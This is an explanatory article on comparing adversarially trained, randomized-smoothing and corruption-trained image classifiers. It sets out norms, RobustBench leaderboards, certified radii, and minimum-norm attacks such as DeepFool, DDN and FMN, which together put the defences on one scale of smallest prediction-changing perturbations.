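# Comparing the Robustness of Adversarially Trained, Randomized-Smoothing and Corruption-Trained Image Classifiers by the Smallest Perturbation That Changes Their Predictions

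## What are the three kinds of defence, and why can their published scores not be compared?

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples. They label most ordinary test images correctly, but someone who knows the network can usually make it mislabel a correctly classified photograph by altering the image too slightly for a person to notice. Fog, blur or heavy compression can cause the same error without anyone intending it.

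Researchers have built three kinds of defence against these failures. Adversarial training trains the network on the most damaging small changes that can be found. Randomized smoothing adds random noise at prediction time and takes a vote, which yields a provable guarantee. Corruption training uses images altered to imitate everyday degradation. Each kind of defence has its own test, and a score on one test can't be converted into a score on another. Whatever its defence, every classifier has a smallest change that alters its prediction, and the size of that change can be compared across defences.

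### Images, perturbations and norms

To a computer, an image is a list of numbers. CIFAR-10, a research dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 × 32 pixels with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers. Images from ImageNet, a harder dataset with a thousand classes, are usually given to the network at 224 × 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers. Image files normally store each number as a level from 0 to 255, and researchers rescale these levels to run from 0 to 1. The size of a change to an image is therefore often written as a fraction such as 8/255, meaning eight levels.

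An image can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel value. The classifier divides this space into regions, each with its own label, and the decision boundary is where the predicted class changes. A perturbation δ is the change added to the original image x to produce x + δ. It changes the prediction when it moves the image across the decision boundary.

The size of δ depends on the ruler, which mathematicians call a norm. Three are in common use:

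- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value.
- The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes.

Suppose one perturbation changes a single value by 1.0 and another changes a hundred values by 0.1 each. Both have ℓ2 length 1, but the first is ten times larger in ℓ∞ (1.0 against 0.1) and ten times smaller in ℓ1 (1 against 10). So "small perturbation" is meaningful only when the norm is specified.

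### Adversarial training

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training*, a survey of the method, write it as a min–max problem:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Here θ denotes the network's weights, and (x, y) is a training image with its correct label. L is the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse, and ε is the largest perturbation size allowed in the chosen ℓp norm. The inner maximization searches for the perturbation that raises the loss most, and the outer minimization adjusts the weights to keep the loss low even under that perturbation.

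The inner search is usually projected gradient descent. It starts from a small random perturbation and computes how the loss changes with each pixel value. In the ℓ∞ version, it then moves every value one fixed step in the direction that raises the loss, and limits the total change to each value to ε. After several such rounds, the network trains on the resulting image. This search can miss the true worst case. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on provable robustness, points out that adversarial training therefore minimizes only a lower bound on the worst-case loss and gives no guarantee about the finished network.

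Adversarially trained classifiers are usually scored by robust accuracy at a single maximum perturbation size, ε. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, the paper behind a public leaderboard of the same name, define robust accuracy as the fraction of data points that the classifier labels correctly under every allowed perturbation. Nobody can compute this exactly for a large network, so evaluators attack each test image and count how many are still classified correctly. The standard tool is AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the classifier still labels correctly after the earlier attacks.

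An image that the network gets wrong without any attack also counts as a failure. The robust score therefore cannot exceed accuracy on unaltered images ("clean accuracy"), which adversarial training tends to lower. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) found that the clean accuracy of ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 models was, on average, 7.6 percentage points lower than that of ordinary models with the same or a closely related architecture.

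### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing starts from an ordinary network, the base classifier f, and builds a new one around it, the smoothed classifier g. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, define it this way:

g(x) = the class c with the highest probability that f(x + η) = c, where η is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ

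Random noise shifts each of the image's numbers independently, typically by about σ. Nobody can calculate exactly how likely a neural network is to return each label under this noise, so in practice a program runs the base classifier on many noisy copies of the image and returns the most common label. The base classifier has to recognise noisy images for this to work, so developers usually train it on them.

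A small perturbation shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies slightly. The old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the vote shares can change only by a limited amount, and a class with a large majority keeps it. Cohen and colleagues use the size of the majority to derive a certified radius, an ℓ2 size below which no perturbation changes the vote. The proof holds with a stated confidence because the vote shares are estimated from a sample.

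Papers on smoothing report certified accuracy at a given radius, which is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius at least that large. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reported certified accuracies of 49% at radius 0.5, 37% at 1.0, 19% at 2.0 and 12% at 3.0. These figures do not all describe one classifier, because each comes from the noise level σ that did best at that radius. Training with more noise allows larger certified radii but lowers accuracy on clean images, from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 44% at σ = 1.0.

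### Training for common corruptions

A common corruption is a degradation that no adversary designed, such as noise, blur, fog or compression. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) built the standard test, ImageNet-C, in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They state that it measures performance on common corruptions rather than worst-case perturbations. It applies 15 types of corruption to the ImageNet test images, each at five levels of severity, which gives 75 altered versions of each image. CIFAR-10-C is the equivalent test for CIFAR-10.

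The defence is data augmentation, which means training the network on altered copies of its images with the correct labels. AugMix, a widely used recipe, puts each image through several random chains of simple operations, such as rotations and changes of contrast, and blends the results with the original. The alterations are supposed to differ from those in the test. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), an earlier account of ImageNet-C, describes the aim as measuring robustness to novel corruptions and rules out training on any of the benchmark's 75. Not every entry in the published rankings follows this rule. One CIFAR-10 model was trained on Gaussian noise, and RobustBench notes that CIFAR-10-C includes this corruption.

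The original score is the mean corruption error. For each of the 15 corruption types, the evaluator adds up the network's error rates at the five severities and divides by the same sum for AlexNet, an early deep network. The score is the average of these 15 ratios, and lower is better. RobustBench instead uses the average accuracy over all corruption types and severities, where higher is better.

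### RobustBench and its separate leaderboards

RobustBench is the closest thing the field has to a common scoreboard. Researchers at Tübingen, EPFL and Princeton set it up because there were thousands of papers on adversarial robustness but no easy way to tell defences that work from those that only make the usual attacks fail. The organizers run the standard evaluation themselves instead of relying on the developers' figures. They also list any lower figure that another attack produces and offer most of the models for download.

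Croce and colleagues keep separate leaderboards for ℓ∞ perturbations, ℓ2 perturbations and common corruptions. The leading scores below for ℓ∞ perturbations and corruptions on CIFAR-10 come from those leaderboards. The scores in the other rows come from the group's list of downloadable models, which is slightly shorter than the full leaderboards.

| Test | What the score allows | Leading score | Ordinary network |
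|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | any change up to 8/255 per value | 73.71% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | any change up to length 0.5 | 84.97% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, corruptions | average over CIFAR-10-C | 92.78% | 73.46% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | any change up to 4/255 per value | 59.68% | 0% |
| ImageNet, corruptions | average over ImageNet-C | 67.55% | 39.48% |

The top entry on the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ leaderboard is a very large network trained with an additional 300 million synthetic images. Two entries tie for first on the CIFAR-10 corruptions leaderboard: an ensemble of heavily pruned networks, and a network trained with NoisyMix, which combines augmentation and noise.

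These rankings have changed little recently. Bunzel counted 186 adversarially trained models on the ℓp leaderboards in July 2026 and found none newer than 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists the same CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ leader. The top model on RobustBench does not always have the best published result. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports an ImageNet model that beat the earlier records for ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 robust accuracy by 11.4, 14.2 and 12.9 points, but RobustBench's ImageNet list does not include it.

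RobustBench has no leaderboard for randomized smoothing. Croce and colleagues admit only classifiers that always return the same answer for the same input. They exclude randomized classifiers because their decisions can change from run to run, which changes the definition of robust accuracy, and because randomness weakens standard attacks whether or not the classifier is robust. They accept that smoothing can provide real guarantees, and they refer readers to other work on such methods. Researchers therefore report certified accuracies in individual papers, at whatever radii they choose.

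### Different norms

The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ tests allow different sets of perturbations, and neither set contains the other. The ℓ2 leader's higher score in the table, 84.97% against 73.71% for the ℓ∞ leader, therefore does not show that it is more robust.

On CIFAR-10, the ℓ∞ limit lets an attacker change all 3,072 values in an image by 8/255 each. The ℓ2 length of that perturbation is 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74, which is three and a half times the limit on the ℓ2 leaderboard. An attacker with an ℓ2 limit of 0.5 can change a single value by about 127 levels, sixteen times what the ℓ∞ leaderboard allows, or change every value equally by only 2.3 levels. Bunzel treats the ℓ2 limit as the weaker threat, which is consistent with the higher scores on that leaderboard, but we cannot tell from the scores how the top model on either leaderboard would do under the other's limit.

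Image resolution changes the picture again, because ℓ2 length grows with the square root of the number of values.

| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet at 224 × 224 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of values | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| ℓ∞ limit on RobustBench | 8/255 | 4/255 |
| Largest ℓ2 length within that limit | 1.74 | 6.1 |
| Largest ℓ1 size within that limit | 96 | 2,361 |
| Typical ℓ2 length of Gaussian noise, σ = 0.25 | 13.9 | 97 |

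The ImageNet limit is half as large per value but permits perturbations three and a half times as long, up to 6.1. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5, which is about a twelfth of that length and, spread evenly over the image, amounts to a third of one level per value. But that radius also covers perturbations that the ℓ∞ limit excludes, such as a change of more than 100 levels to a single value. The 49% at that radius and the 59.68% on the ImageNet ℓ∞ board therefore measure robustness to different sets of perturbations.

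The last row of the table is easy to misread, because a network that tolerates long random noise can still fail against a much shorter attack. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise with σ = 0.25 has an expected squared length of 3,072 × 0.25², or 192, so its typical length is about 13.9. That is eight times the longest perturbation on the ℓ∞ board, yet a suitably trained network still recognises most images with this noise. Random noise spreads its length over thousands of directions and moves the image by only about 0.25 along any single direction fixed in advance. An attacker can put the whole length into the one direction that leads to the decision boundary. This is why a smoothed classifier can vote over noise of length 97 on ImageNet and have a certified radius of 0.5.

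### Worst case and average case

On the ℓp leaderboards, an image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under every perturbation the attacks try within the limit. The corruptions leaderboards instead report average accuracy over test images fixed in advance. If a network recognises a photograph in 74 of its 75 ImageNet-C versions, it scores 98.7% for that photograph under the average, but would score zero under a worst-case rule over the same 75 versions.

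RobustBench includes the same ordinary network, trained with no special defence, on all its CIFAR-10 leaderboards. Its accuracy is 94.78% on clean images, 73.46% on corrupted images and 0% on both ℓp boards. The corruption leader's 92.78% is therefore a gain of about 19 points over this baseline, while the ℓ∞ leader's 73.71% is a gain of almost 74. These gains are not comparable either, because the corruption test applies fixed changes such as fog and blur, whereas the ℓ∞ test deliberately searches for perturbations that cause errors.

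Corruptions also have no common size limit. A severity level sets the strength of one type of corruption, and the designers did not choose it to match any ℓp norm. Heavy fog visibly changes nearly every pixel, so it falls far outside the limits of the ℓp leaderboards. A network may classify the foggy image correctly and still have a decision boundary very close to the clear original, in a direction in which fog does not change the image.

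### Attacks and proofs

Robust accuracy measured with an attack is an upper bound on the true figure, because a better attack might have changed more predictions. Certified accuracy is a lower bound, because an image without a certificate may still be safe when the proof is too weak to show it. Brau and colleagues stress that being robust and being provably robust are separate properties. For instance, heavy augmentation may make a model hard to fool without providing a way to prove it.

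So if one classifier scores 60% under attack and another has a certified accuracy of 49%, these scores don't determine which is more robust, even at the same perturbation size in the same norm. The first classifier's true robust accuracy is at most 60%, and the second's is at least 49%.

Upper bounds of this kind can fall when evaluators try further attacks. MeanSparse, a method that adds a filtering step to an already trained network, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack on the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ board, which would put it first. A further attack, which replaces the filtering step with a smoother function when computing gradients, lowered the score to 73.10% and moved the model to second place. Bunzel, who ranks by AutoAttack alone, names MeanSparse as the most robust model. Other networks' scores fell further, one on the same board from 71.28% to 64.20% when evaluators reused perturbations made against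 the model it was built from, and another from 18.50% to 7.40% when they ran one of AutoAttack's attacks with 30 random starts instead of one.

Only one entry on that leaderboard has a proven accuracy as well as an accuracy under attack. It is a small five-layer network with 32.24% provable accuracy and 32.64% under attack, so its true robust accuracy lies between those two figures. But its clean accuracy is only 44.73%, less than half that of the ordinary network. The leading entries have no proven lower bound, so nobody knows how far the best one's true robust accuracy falls below its 73.71% under attack.

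## How does the smallest prediction-changing perturbation put classifiers on one scale?

For each image, an evaluator can measure the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's label, whereas a leaderboard fixes one size and counts the errors that attacks can cause within it. When measured in the same norm, these minimum sizes are in the same units for all three kinds of defence.

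### The minimum distance

For a classifier f and a chosen norm p, the minimum distance of an image x is

d(x) = min ‖δ‖ₚ such that f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), with every value of x + δ between 0 and 1

The condition on the values keeps x + δ a valid image. Geometrically, d(x) is the distance from x to the nearest point of the decision boundary.

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) defines a classifier's robustness at an image as the ℓ2 length of the smallest perturbation that changes its prediction. To score a whole classifier, the paper divides each of these lengths by the ℓ2 length of the image and averages the results. One of its CIFAR-10 networks scored 0.023, so the perturbations that changed the network's predictions were on average 2.3% as long as the images.

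The distance between images of different classes also limits how large minimum distances can be, whatever the defence. Suppose a classifier correctly labels two images of different classes that lie a distance D apart. The predicted label must change somewhere on the straight line between them, so their two minimum distances cannot add up to more than D. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) reports the gaps between differently labelled images in several datasets. Among 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, the closest pair with different labels is 3.61 apart in ℓ2, so at least one of those two images has a minimum distance of about 1.8 or less under any classifier that gets both right. The smallest gap in ℓ∞ is 0.27. The leaderboard limits of 0.5 in ℓ2 and 8/255 (about 0.03) in ℓ∞ are well below these figures, which leaves room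 for better classifiers.

### Images that the classifier already gets wrong

"The prediction changes" and "the prediction is wrong" are different conditions. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three definitions of a successful perturbation in the literature:

- **Prediction change:** the new prediction differs from the old one.
- **Corrupted instance:** the new prediction differs from the true label of the original image.
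- **Error region:** the new prediction differs from the true label of the changed image.

All three definitions agree when the classifier labels the original image correctly and the perturbation is too small to alter what the image shows. Diochnos and colleagues prefer the error-region definition because it alone guarantees that the classifier has made a mistake. But *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out that evaluators usually can't apply it, since they don't have true labels for the perturbed images. In practice, they choose between the other two, which differ only for images that the classifier gets wrong before any perturbation.

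If a classifier labels a photograph of a cat "dog", the smallest perturbation that gives a wrong prediction is zero, because the prediction is already wrong. The smallest perturbation that changes the prediction is the image's distance from the edge of the "dog" region, and crossing that edge may correct the mistake. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) calls the plot for wrong predictions a "robustness curve" and the plot for changed predictions a "margin curve". The gap between the two curves depends on how many images the classifier gets wrong and how far those images lie from the boundary. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (Mickisch, Assion and colleagues, 2020) found that misclassified images are on average significantly closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones.

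Robustness benchmarks normally assign a misclassified image a distance of zero, so the average distance also depends on accuracy. Suppose classifier A labels 90% of images correctly with an average distance of 0.5 on those images, and classifier B labels 75% correctly with an average of 0.6. With errors counted as zero, both average 0.45. Averaging only over the images each classifier labels correctly favours B, but B's average leaves out more of the difficult images. A fairer comparison uses only the images that both classifiers label correctly and reports clean accuracy separately.

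### From distances to a curve

Once an evaluator has a distance for every test image, robust accuracy at any perturbation size follows by counting:

ρ(ε) = the share of test images with d(x) > ε, where d(x) = 0 for misclassified images

Plotting ρ against ε gives the robustness–perturbation curve, and a leaderboard score is one point on it. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021) say in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* that the main advantage of searching for the smallest perturbation is that one run per image gives the accuracy at every perturbation size, whereas an attack with a fixed limit must be rerun for each new limit.

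Suppose a test set has five images with distances 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.9 and 1.5. The curve starts at 80%, the clean accuracy, and falls by 20 points at each of the four positive distances until it reaches zero at 1.5. Robust accuracy at ε = 0.5 is 40%. Two summaries are common:

- The **median** distance is 0.4, the size at which at least half the images have failed.
- The **area under the curve** is 0.6, which is also the average of the five distances. The two are always equal when misclassified images count as zero and the area extends to the point where the curve reaches zero.

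Failed searches affect the median less than the average. Pintor and colleagues record an infinite distance when an attack finds nothing, which makes the average meaningless, but the median stays finite as long as fewer than half the searches fail. However, the median doesn't show how large the distances above it are. The small five-layer network on the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ leaderboard misclassifies more than half of the clean images, so its median distance is zero, even though its predictions are proven correct for 32% of images under perturbations of up to 8/255.

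The area under the curve uses the whole curve but still depends on clean accuracy. In *AttackBench*, a benchmark of attacks, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) therefore warn that areas from different models are not directly comparable. They also check the attack by looking at whether the curve reaches zero. A curve that never does indicates a faulty attack, because an attacker with no limit on perturbation size could replace any image with one from another class.

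The full curve is worth the trouble because curves cross. Risse and colleagues compared small CIFAR-10 networks under ℓ∞ perturbations at three sizes that published evaluations commonly use. Their results, converted here from error rates to robust accuracies, were:

| Training method | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
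| Training on a provable bound on the loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Margin regularization with adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Margin regularization for several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training ranks first at 1/255 and last of the four defences at 8/255. Risse and colleagues also proved that for any two finite lists of perturbation sizes with no sizes in common, there is a dataset and a pair of classifiers such that one classifier is more robust at every size on the first list and the other is more robust at every size on the second. Yet of the 22 adversarial robustness papers they checked from three leading conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 gave results for a single size. Only five examined a wide range of sizes, and three of those were about randomized smoothing, where each image's certificate has its own radius.

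### The choice of norm

The minimum distance removes the need to choose ε, but it still requires a norm, and the choice can reverse a ranking. A linear classifier shows why, because its distance has an exact formula. Such a classifier computes a weighted sum w·x + b and picks one of two labels by its sign. Call the size of that sum the margin. To change the label, a perturbation has to cancel the margin, so w·δ must be at least as large as the margin in the opposite direction. Hölder's inequality states that |w·δ| is at most ‖δ‖ₚ × ‖w‖_q, where q is the "dual" of p, defined by 1/p + 1/q = 1. It follows that

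d(x) = margin / ‖w‖_q

and a suitable choice of δ reaches this bound exactly. The dual of ℓ2 is ℓ2 itself, and ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are duals of each other. So the ℓ∞ distance is the margin divided by the sum of the absolute weights.

Consider two linear classifiers of a two-pixel image, ignoring the limits on pixel values:

| | Weights | Margin | ℓ2 distance | ℓ∞ distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | (3, 4) | 10 | 10 / 5 = 2.0 | 10 / 7 = 1.43 |
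| Classifier B | (5, 0) | 9.5 | 9.5 / 5 = 1.9 | 9.5 / 5 = 1.9 |

Classifier A is more robust in ℓ2, but classifier B is more robust in ℓ∞. The ℓ∞ norm measures only the largest change to any pixel, so changing both pixels by 1.43 counts the same as changing one by 1.43. A uses both pixels, and the two changes together cancel its margin. B ignores one of the pixels, so changing that pixel doesn't help the attacker.

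Göpfert and colleagues showed that changing the norm only stretches or compresses the curve of a single linear classifier. Risse and colleagues added that, even for linear classifiers, two curves can cross in ℓ2 but not in ℓ∞. With curved boundaries, the shape of the curve changes too. Göpfert and colleagues placed points at an ℓ2 distance of exactly 1 from a parabola-shaped boundary. The ℓ2 curve drops all at once, while the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ curves drop in several steps because the points lie at different distances from the boundary in those norms.

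A minimum distance in one norm only loosely limits the minimum distance in another. If a CIFAR-10 image has a minimum ℓ∞ distance of 8/255, its minimum ℓ2 distance can be anything from 0.03, the length when a single value changes by that much, to 1.74, the length when all of them do. Göpfert and colleagues note that robustness in ℓ∞ at some size guarantees robustness in every other ℓp norm at the same size, but an ℓ2 guarantee of 0.03 covers only a small fraction of the 0.5 that the ℓ2 leaderboard allows. Evaluators therefore need to measure each norm separately and compare classifiers within it.

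### Searching with gradients

A neural network has no formula for the smallest label-changing perturbation like the one for a linear classifier. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (Croce, Rauber and Hein, 2019) explains the difficulty for networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of images into many-sided regions and is linear within each. A program can efficiently find the smallest label-changing perturbation inside any one region, but to be sure of the overall minimum it would have to check every region, and there are far too many. The general problem is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case efficiently.

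Evaluators therefore search with the gradient, the list of numbers that measure how much each score changes when a single pixel value changes slightly. The main methods use the gradient in different ways.

DeepFool treats the network as linear near the current point. It applies the linear formula to every competing class, moves to the nearest resulting boundary, and repeats from there until the label changes. The version for other norms uses the dual norm in the same formula. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues state that the method is greedy and may not find the smallest perturbation. It stops soon after crossing the boundary and does not search for a closer crossing point.

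The Carlini–Wagner attack, from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), minimizes the perturbation's squared length, ‖δ‖₂², plus a constant c times a penalty that stays positive until the attack succeeds. If c is too small, the search returns a tiny perturbation that leaves the label unchanged, and if c is too large, it returns one that is longer than necessary. The attack is slow because it has to try several values of c for every image.

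DDN (decoupling direction and norm) has no such constant. At each step it takes a direction from the gradient and rescales the perturbation to a set length, which it reduces if the label has changed and increases if it hasn't. It works only for ℓ2.

Pintor and colleagues built the fast minimum-norm attack, FMN, to extend the approach of DDN to other norms. It uses a loss L equal to the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, so L is negative exactly when the classifier is wrong. FMN keeps a current perturbation δ and a current limit ε on its size, and adjusts both in every round:

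1. **Start.** FMN begins at the original image with δ = 0. It can also begin at an image from another class, in which case it first runs a ten-step binary search along the line between the two images to get close to the boundary.
2. **Measure.** It computes L at the current point, together with the gradient g of L.
3. **Set the limit before any success.** While no perturbation has yet changed the label, FMN estimates how far away the boundary is with the linear formula and sets ε = ‖δ‖ₚ + L / ‖g‖_q.
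4. **Tighten or loosen the limit after a success.** If the current image is misclassified, FMN saves δ if it is the smallest so far and lowers ε by a small fraction γ. If the current image is back on the correct side, FMN raises ε by the fraction γ.
5. **Move.** It takes a step of fixed length in the direction that lowers L fastest. If the new δ is larger than ε, FMN projects it back to the nearest perturbation within the limit. It then clips any pixel value outside the range from 0 to 1.
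6. **Repeat with smaller steps.** Both γ and the step length shrink gradually over the run. At the end FMN returns the smallest successful perturbation it has saved.

For classifier A above, step 3 gives the exact answer in the first round, ε = 0 + 10/5 = 2 in ℓ2. A network's boundary is curved, so the first estimate is usually off, and the search crosses the boundary back and forth while moving along it towards a closer point. With γ = 0.05, for instance, a success at size 2.1 lowers the limit to about 2.0. If the next attempt fails, the limit rises again and the search continues from a slightly different place. *HO-FMN* (2024), which tunes the settings of FMN, describes a variant that starts with no limit, so that the early steps can explore freely.

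FMN differs from DDN mainly in step 5. DDN rescales every perturbation to length ε, while FMN shortens only those longer than ε. Pintor and colleagues argue that constant rescaling hinders the search in other norms, especially those that favour changing few pixels.

### Upper and lower limits

A gradient search can stop at a point where every small move makes things worse even though a closer crossing exists elsewhere. The perturbation it returns does change the label, so its size can't be below the minimum distance, but it can be far above it. A certificate works from the other side. For every image with a valid certificate,

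certified radius ≤ minimum distance ≤ found distance

For a single image, an attack gives an upper bound on the smallest prediction-changing perturbation and a certificate gives a lower bound, just as they do for robust accuracy over a test set. If an attack finds a distance of 0.8 for one classifier and 0.6 for another, the ranking is certain only if the first classifier also has a certified radius of at least 0.6. Most adversarially trained and corruption-trained networks have no certificates large enough to be useful, so comparisons between defence families rely on the distances that attacks find. These distances rank classifiers correctly if the attack overshoots the smallest perturbation by similar amounts on every classifier. Evaluators have to check this assumption.

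Attacks can miss the smallest perturbation and so overestimate a classifier's robustness. Croce, Rauber and Hein attacked ReLU networks by computing the exact smallest prediction-changing perturbation within each of several hundred linear regions per image, always searching next near the best point so far. They found that established attacks overestimated ℓ2 robustness, in some cases by a large margin, on networks adversarially trained against ℓ∞ perturbations and on networks trained to be provably robust. The size of the error depended on how the network was trained. This is the most damaging kind of error for a comparison of defence types, because it can look like a real difference between them.

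### How much attacks differ in quality

Pintor and colleagues ran five attacks on an adversarially trained classifier of MNIST, a dataset of small handwritten digits. Each attack had about a thousand queries per image, and they chose the best settings for each image. The median ℓ2 distance was 4.22 with Carlini–Wagner, 1.71 with DDN and 1.23 with FMN. All three figures are for the same classifier, whose true median is at most 1.23. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the five attacks' medians were much closer, ranging from 0.61 to 0.67. When each attack used the same settings for every image, they ranged from 0.66 to 0.86.

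FMN did not always find the smallest perturbations. On one MNIST network trained for provable robustness, its median perturbation was 0.94, compared with 0.79 for DDN. Pintor and colleagues suggest that noisy gradients and flat regions around the clean images hindered FMN's first steps.

AttackBench is a much larger test of the same kind. Cinà and colleagues ran 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks on five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models. Each attack could use at most 2,000 queries per image, counting forward and backward passes. For every image they kept the smallest distance that any of the attacks found, and used these as the best available estimate of the truth. An attack's optimality score is then

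(a × ε₀ − area for this attack) / (a × ε₀ − area for the best distances)

where a is the clean accuracy and ε₀ is the size at which the best curve reaches zero. An attack scores 100% if it matches the best distance on every image and 0% if it finds nothing within ε₀. For example, on a model with perfect clean accuracy and ε₀ = 1, an attack with an area of 0.7 scores 50% if the best area is 0.4.

The averages over the five CIFAR-10 models cover a wide range:

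| Norm | Best implementation | Worst implementation |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | PDPGD, 93.2% | APGD in the ART library, 25.6% |
| ℓ2 | DDN, 92.9% | BIM in the ART library, 22.6% |
| ℓ∞ | targeted APGD, 97.6% | BB in the Foolbox library, 32.0% |

APGD, the projected-gradient attack inside AutoAttack, appears at both ends of the table because its implementations differ. In ℓ1, the original code scored 90.9%. The ART version scored lower because it used five random starts instead of one and ran out of queries before it could try smaller perturbations. On ImageNet in ℓ2, another library's APGD scored 95.9% and the original only 36.2%, and Cinà and colleagues noted that the two used different loss functions. They also found programming errors, and many attacks that return the last perturbation they tried even when an earlier one was smaller. The name of the attack is therefore not enough to judge how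 good a paper's reported distances are.

DeepFool's ℓ2 scores were poor, at 40.6% in one library and 32.3% in another. Several studies of decision boundaries, including one by Mickisch and colleagues, used DeepFool to estimate distances to the boundary. Their estimates are still valid upper bounds on the true distances, but are probably loose.

No single attack reached 100%. Different attacks did best on different images, which is a reason to run several and keep the smallest perturbation found for each image.

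### Thirty adversarially trained models on one scale

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, used this idea to rank defences. They tested 30 adversarially trained models, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet. For each model, they measured distances on 1,000 images in ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ and ℓ0, which counts the values or pixels changed. Developers had trained 22 of the 30 models only against ℓ∞ perturbations.

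Their pool contains seven minimum-norm attacks, including FMN, DDN and a version of APGD that they rebuilt to search for the smallest perturbation. Most can restart from random points, and all can target each of the nine most likely wrong classes in turn. The attack frontier is the curve obtained by taking the smallest distance that any attack in the pool finds for each image. Running the whole pool takes many queries, so Scionis and colleagues selected combinations that need fewer. Their procedure starts with no attacks and repeatedly assigns more queries to whichever attack moves the combination's curve closest to the frontier per query. They stopped at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image, chose the combinations on 17 of the models and tested them on the other 13.

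The obvious comparison is with AutoAttack. To obtain whole curves from a tool built for one fixed ε, Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten sizes per model and interpolated between them. The table counts the held-out models on which the 12,000-query combination did at least as well as AutoAttack:

| Norm | Over the whole curve | At the standard ε | Average gain at the standard ε |
|---|---|---|---|
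| ℓ1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points |
| ℓ2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points |
| ℓ∞ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | −0.2 points |

A gain means lower robust accuracy and therefore a stronger attack, so AutoAttack remains slightly better at the standard ℓ∞ size. It used at most about 6,700 queries per image on these models. The new combinations do better over the whole curve, but the measure favours them because the attack frontier comes from the same pool of attacks. A score of 99% means that a combination nearly matches its pool as a whole, which could still be some way from the true minimum.

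To rank the defences, Scionis and colleagues build a second frontier by taking, for each image, the largest found distance among all the models, as if one ideal classifier combined the best of each. A model's Defense Optimality Index is the area under its curve divided by the area under this defence frontier. Each area is an average of distances, so the index is the model's average found distance divided by the ideal classifier's. The best CIFAR-10 models score 87.7% in ℓ∞ and 82.0% in ℓ2, so no model is the most robust on every image.

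A conventional robustness ranking can change with the choice of ε. Scionis and colleagues recomputed AutoAttack's ranking at ten perturbation sizes. In ℓ2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places across that range. In ℓ∞, all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two. At the standard ℓ2 size of 0.5, a CIFAR-10 network trained against ℓ∞ has a robust accuracy of 70.3%, compared with 58.9% for one trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ together. At larger sizes the order reverses, and over the whole curve the second network is slightly ahead, with an index of 60.4% against 59.5%.

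Some of this reordering is less worrying because any robustness ranking at very small perturbation sizes is close to a ranking by clean accuracy, which varies considerably among adversarially trained models. In ℓ∞, Scionis and colleagues found only one pair of models whose order reverses solely beyond the standard size, so most of the ℓ∞ reordering probably happens at smaller sizes. The index also replaces the choice of a single ε with equal weight for every size up to the largest distance in the pool, including sizes that matter to nobody, and high clean accuracy raises it. Scionis and colleagues advise looking at the part of the curve where robustness matters for the application.

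They also propose a way to reject a weak defence early. Further queries can only lower a model's curve, so if a new model's curve after 4,000 queries is already below an established model's curve after 12,000, spending the rest of the query budget cannot raise it above the established one. This holds as long as the established model's curve stays where it is, but that curve is also only an upper limit, and a better attack might lower it below the new model's.

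The models' ranking is fairly stable as the budget grows. It is the same at all three budgets in six of the eight combinations of norm and dataset.

None of this yet compares the three defence families. The 30 models include no smoothed or corruption-trained classifiers, and every attack in the pool needs gradients. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that such attacks cannot faithfully evaluate defences with misleading gradients or non-differentiable parts. The majority vote of a smoothed classifier is non-differentiable. However, their calculation needs only the distance found for each image, so it would work equally well with distances from a search that uses only the predicted label.

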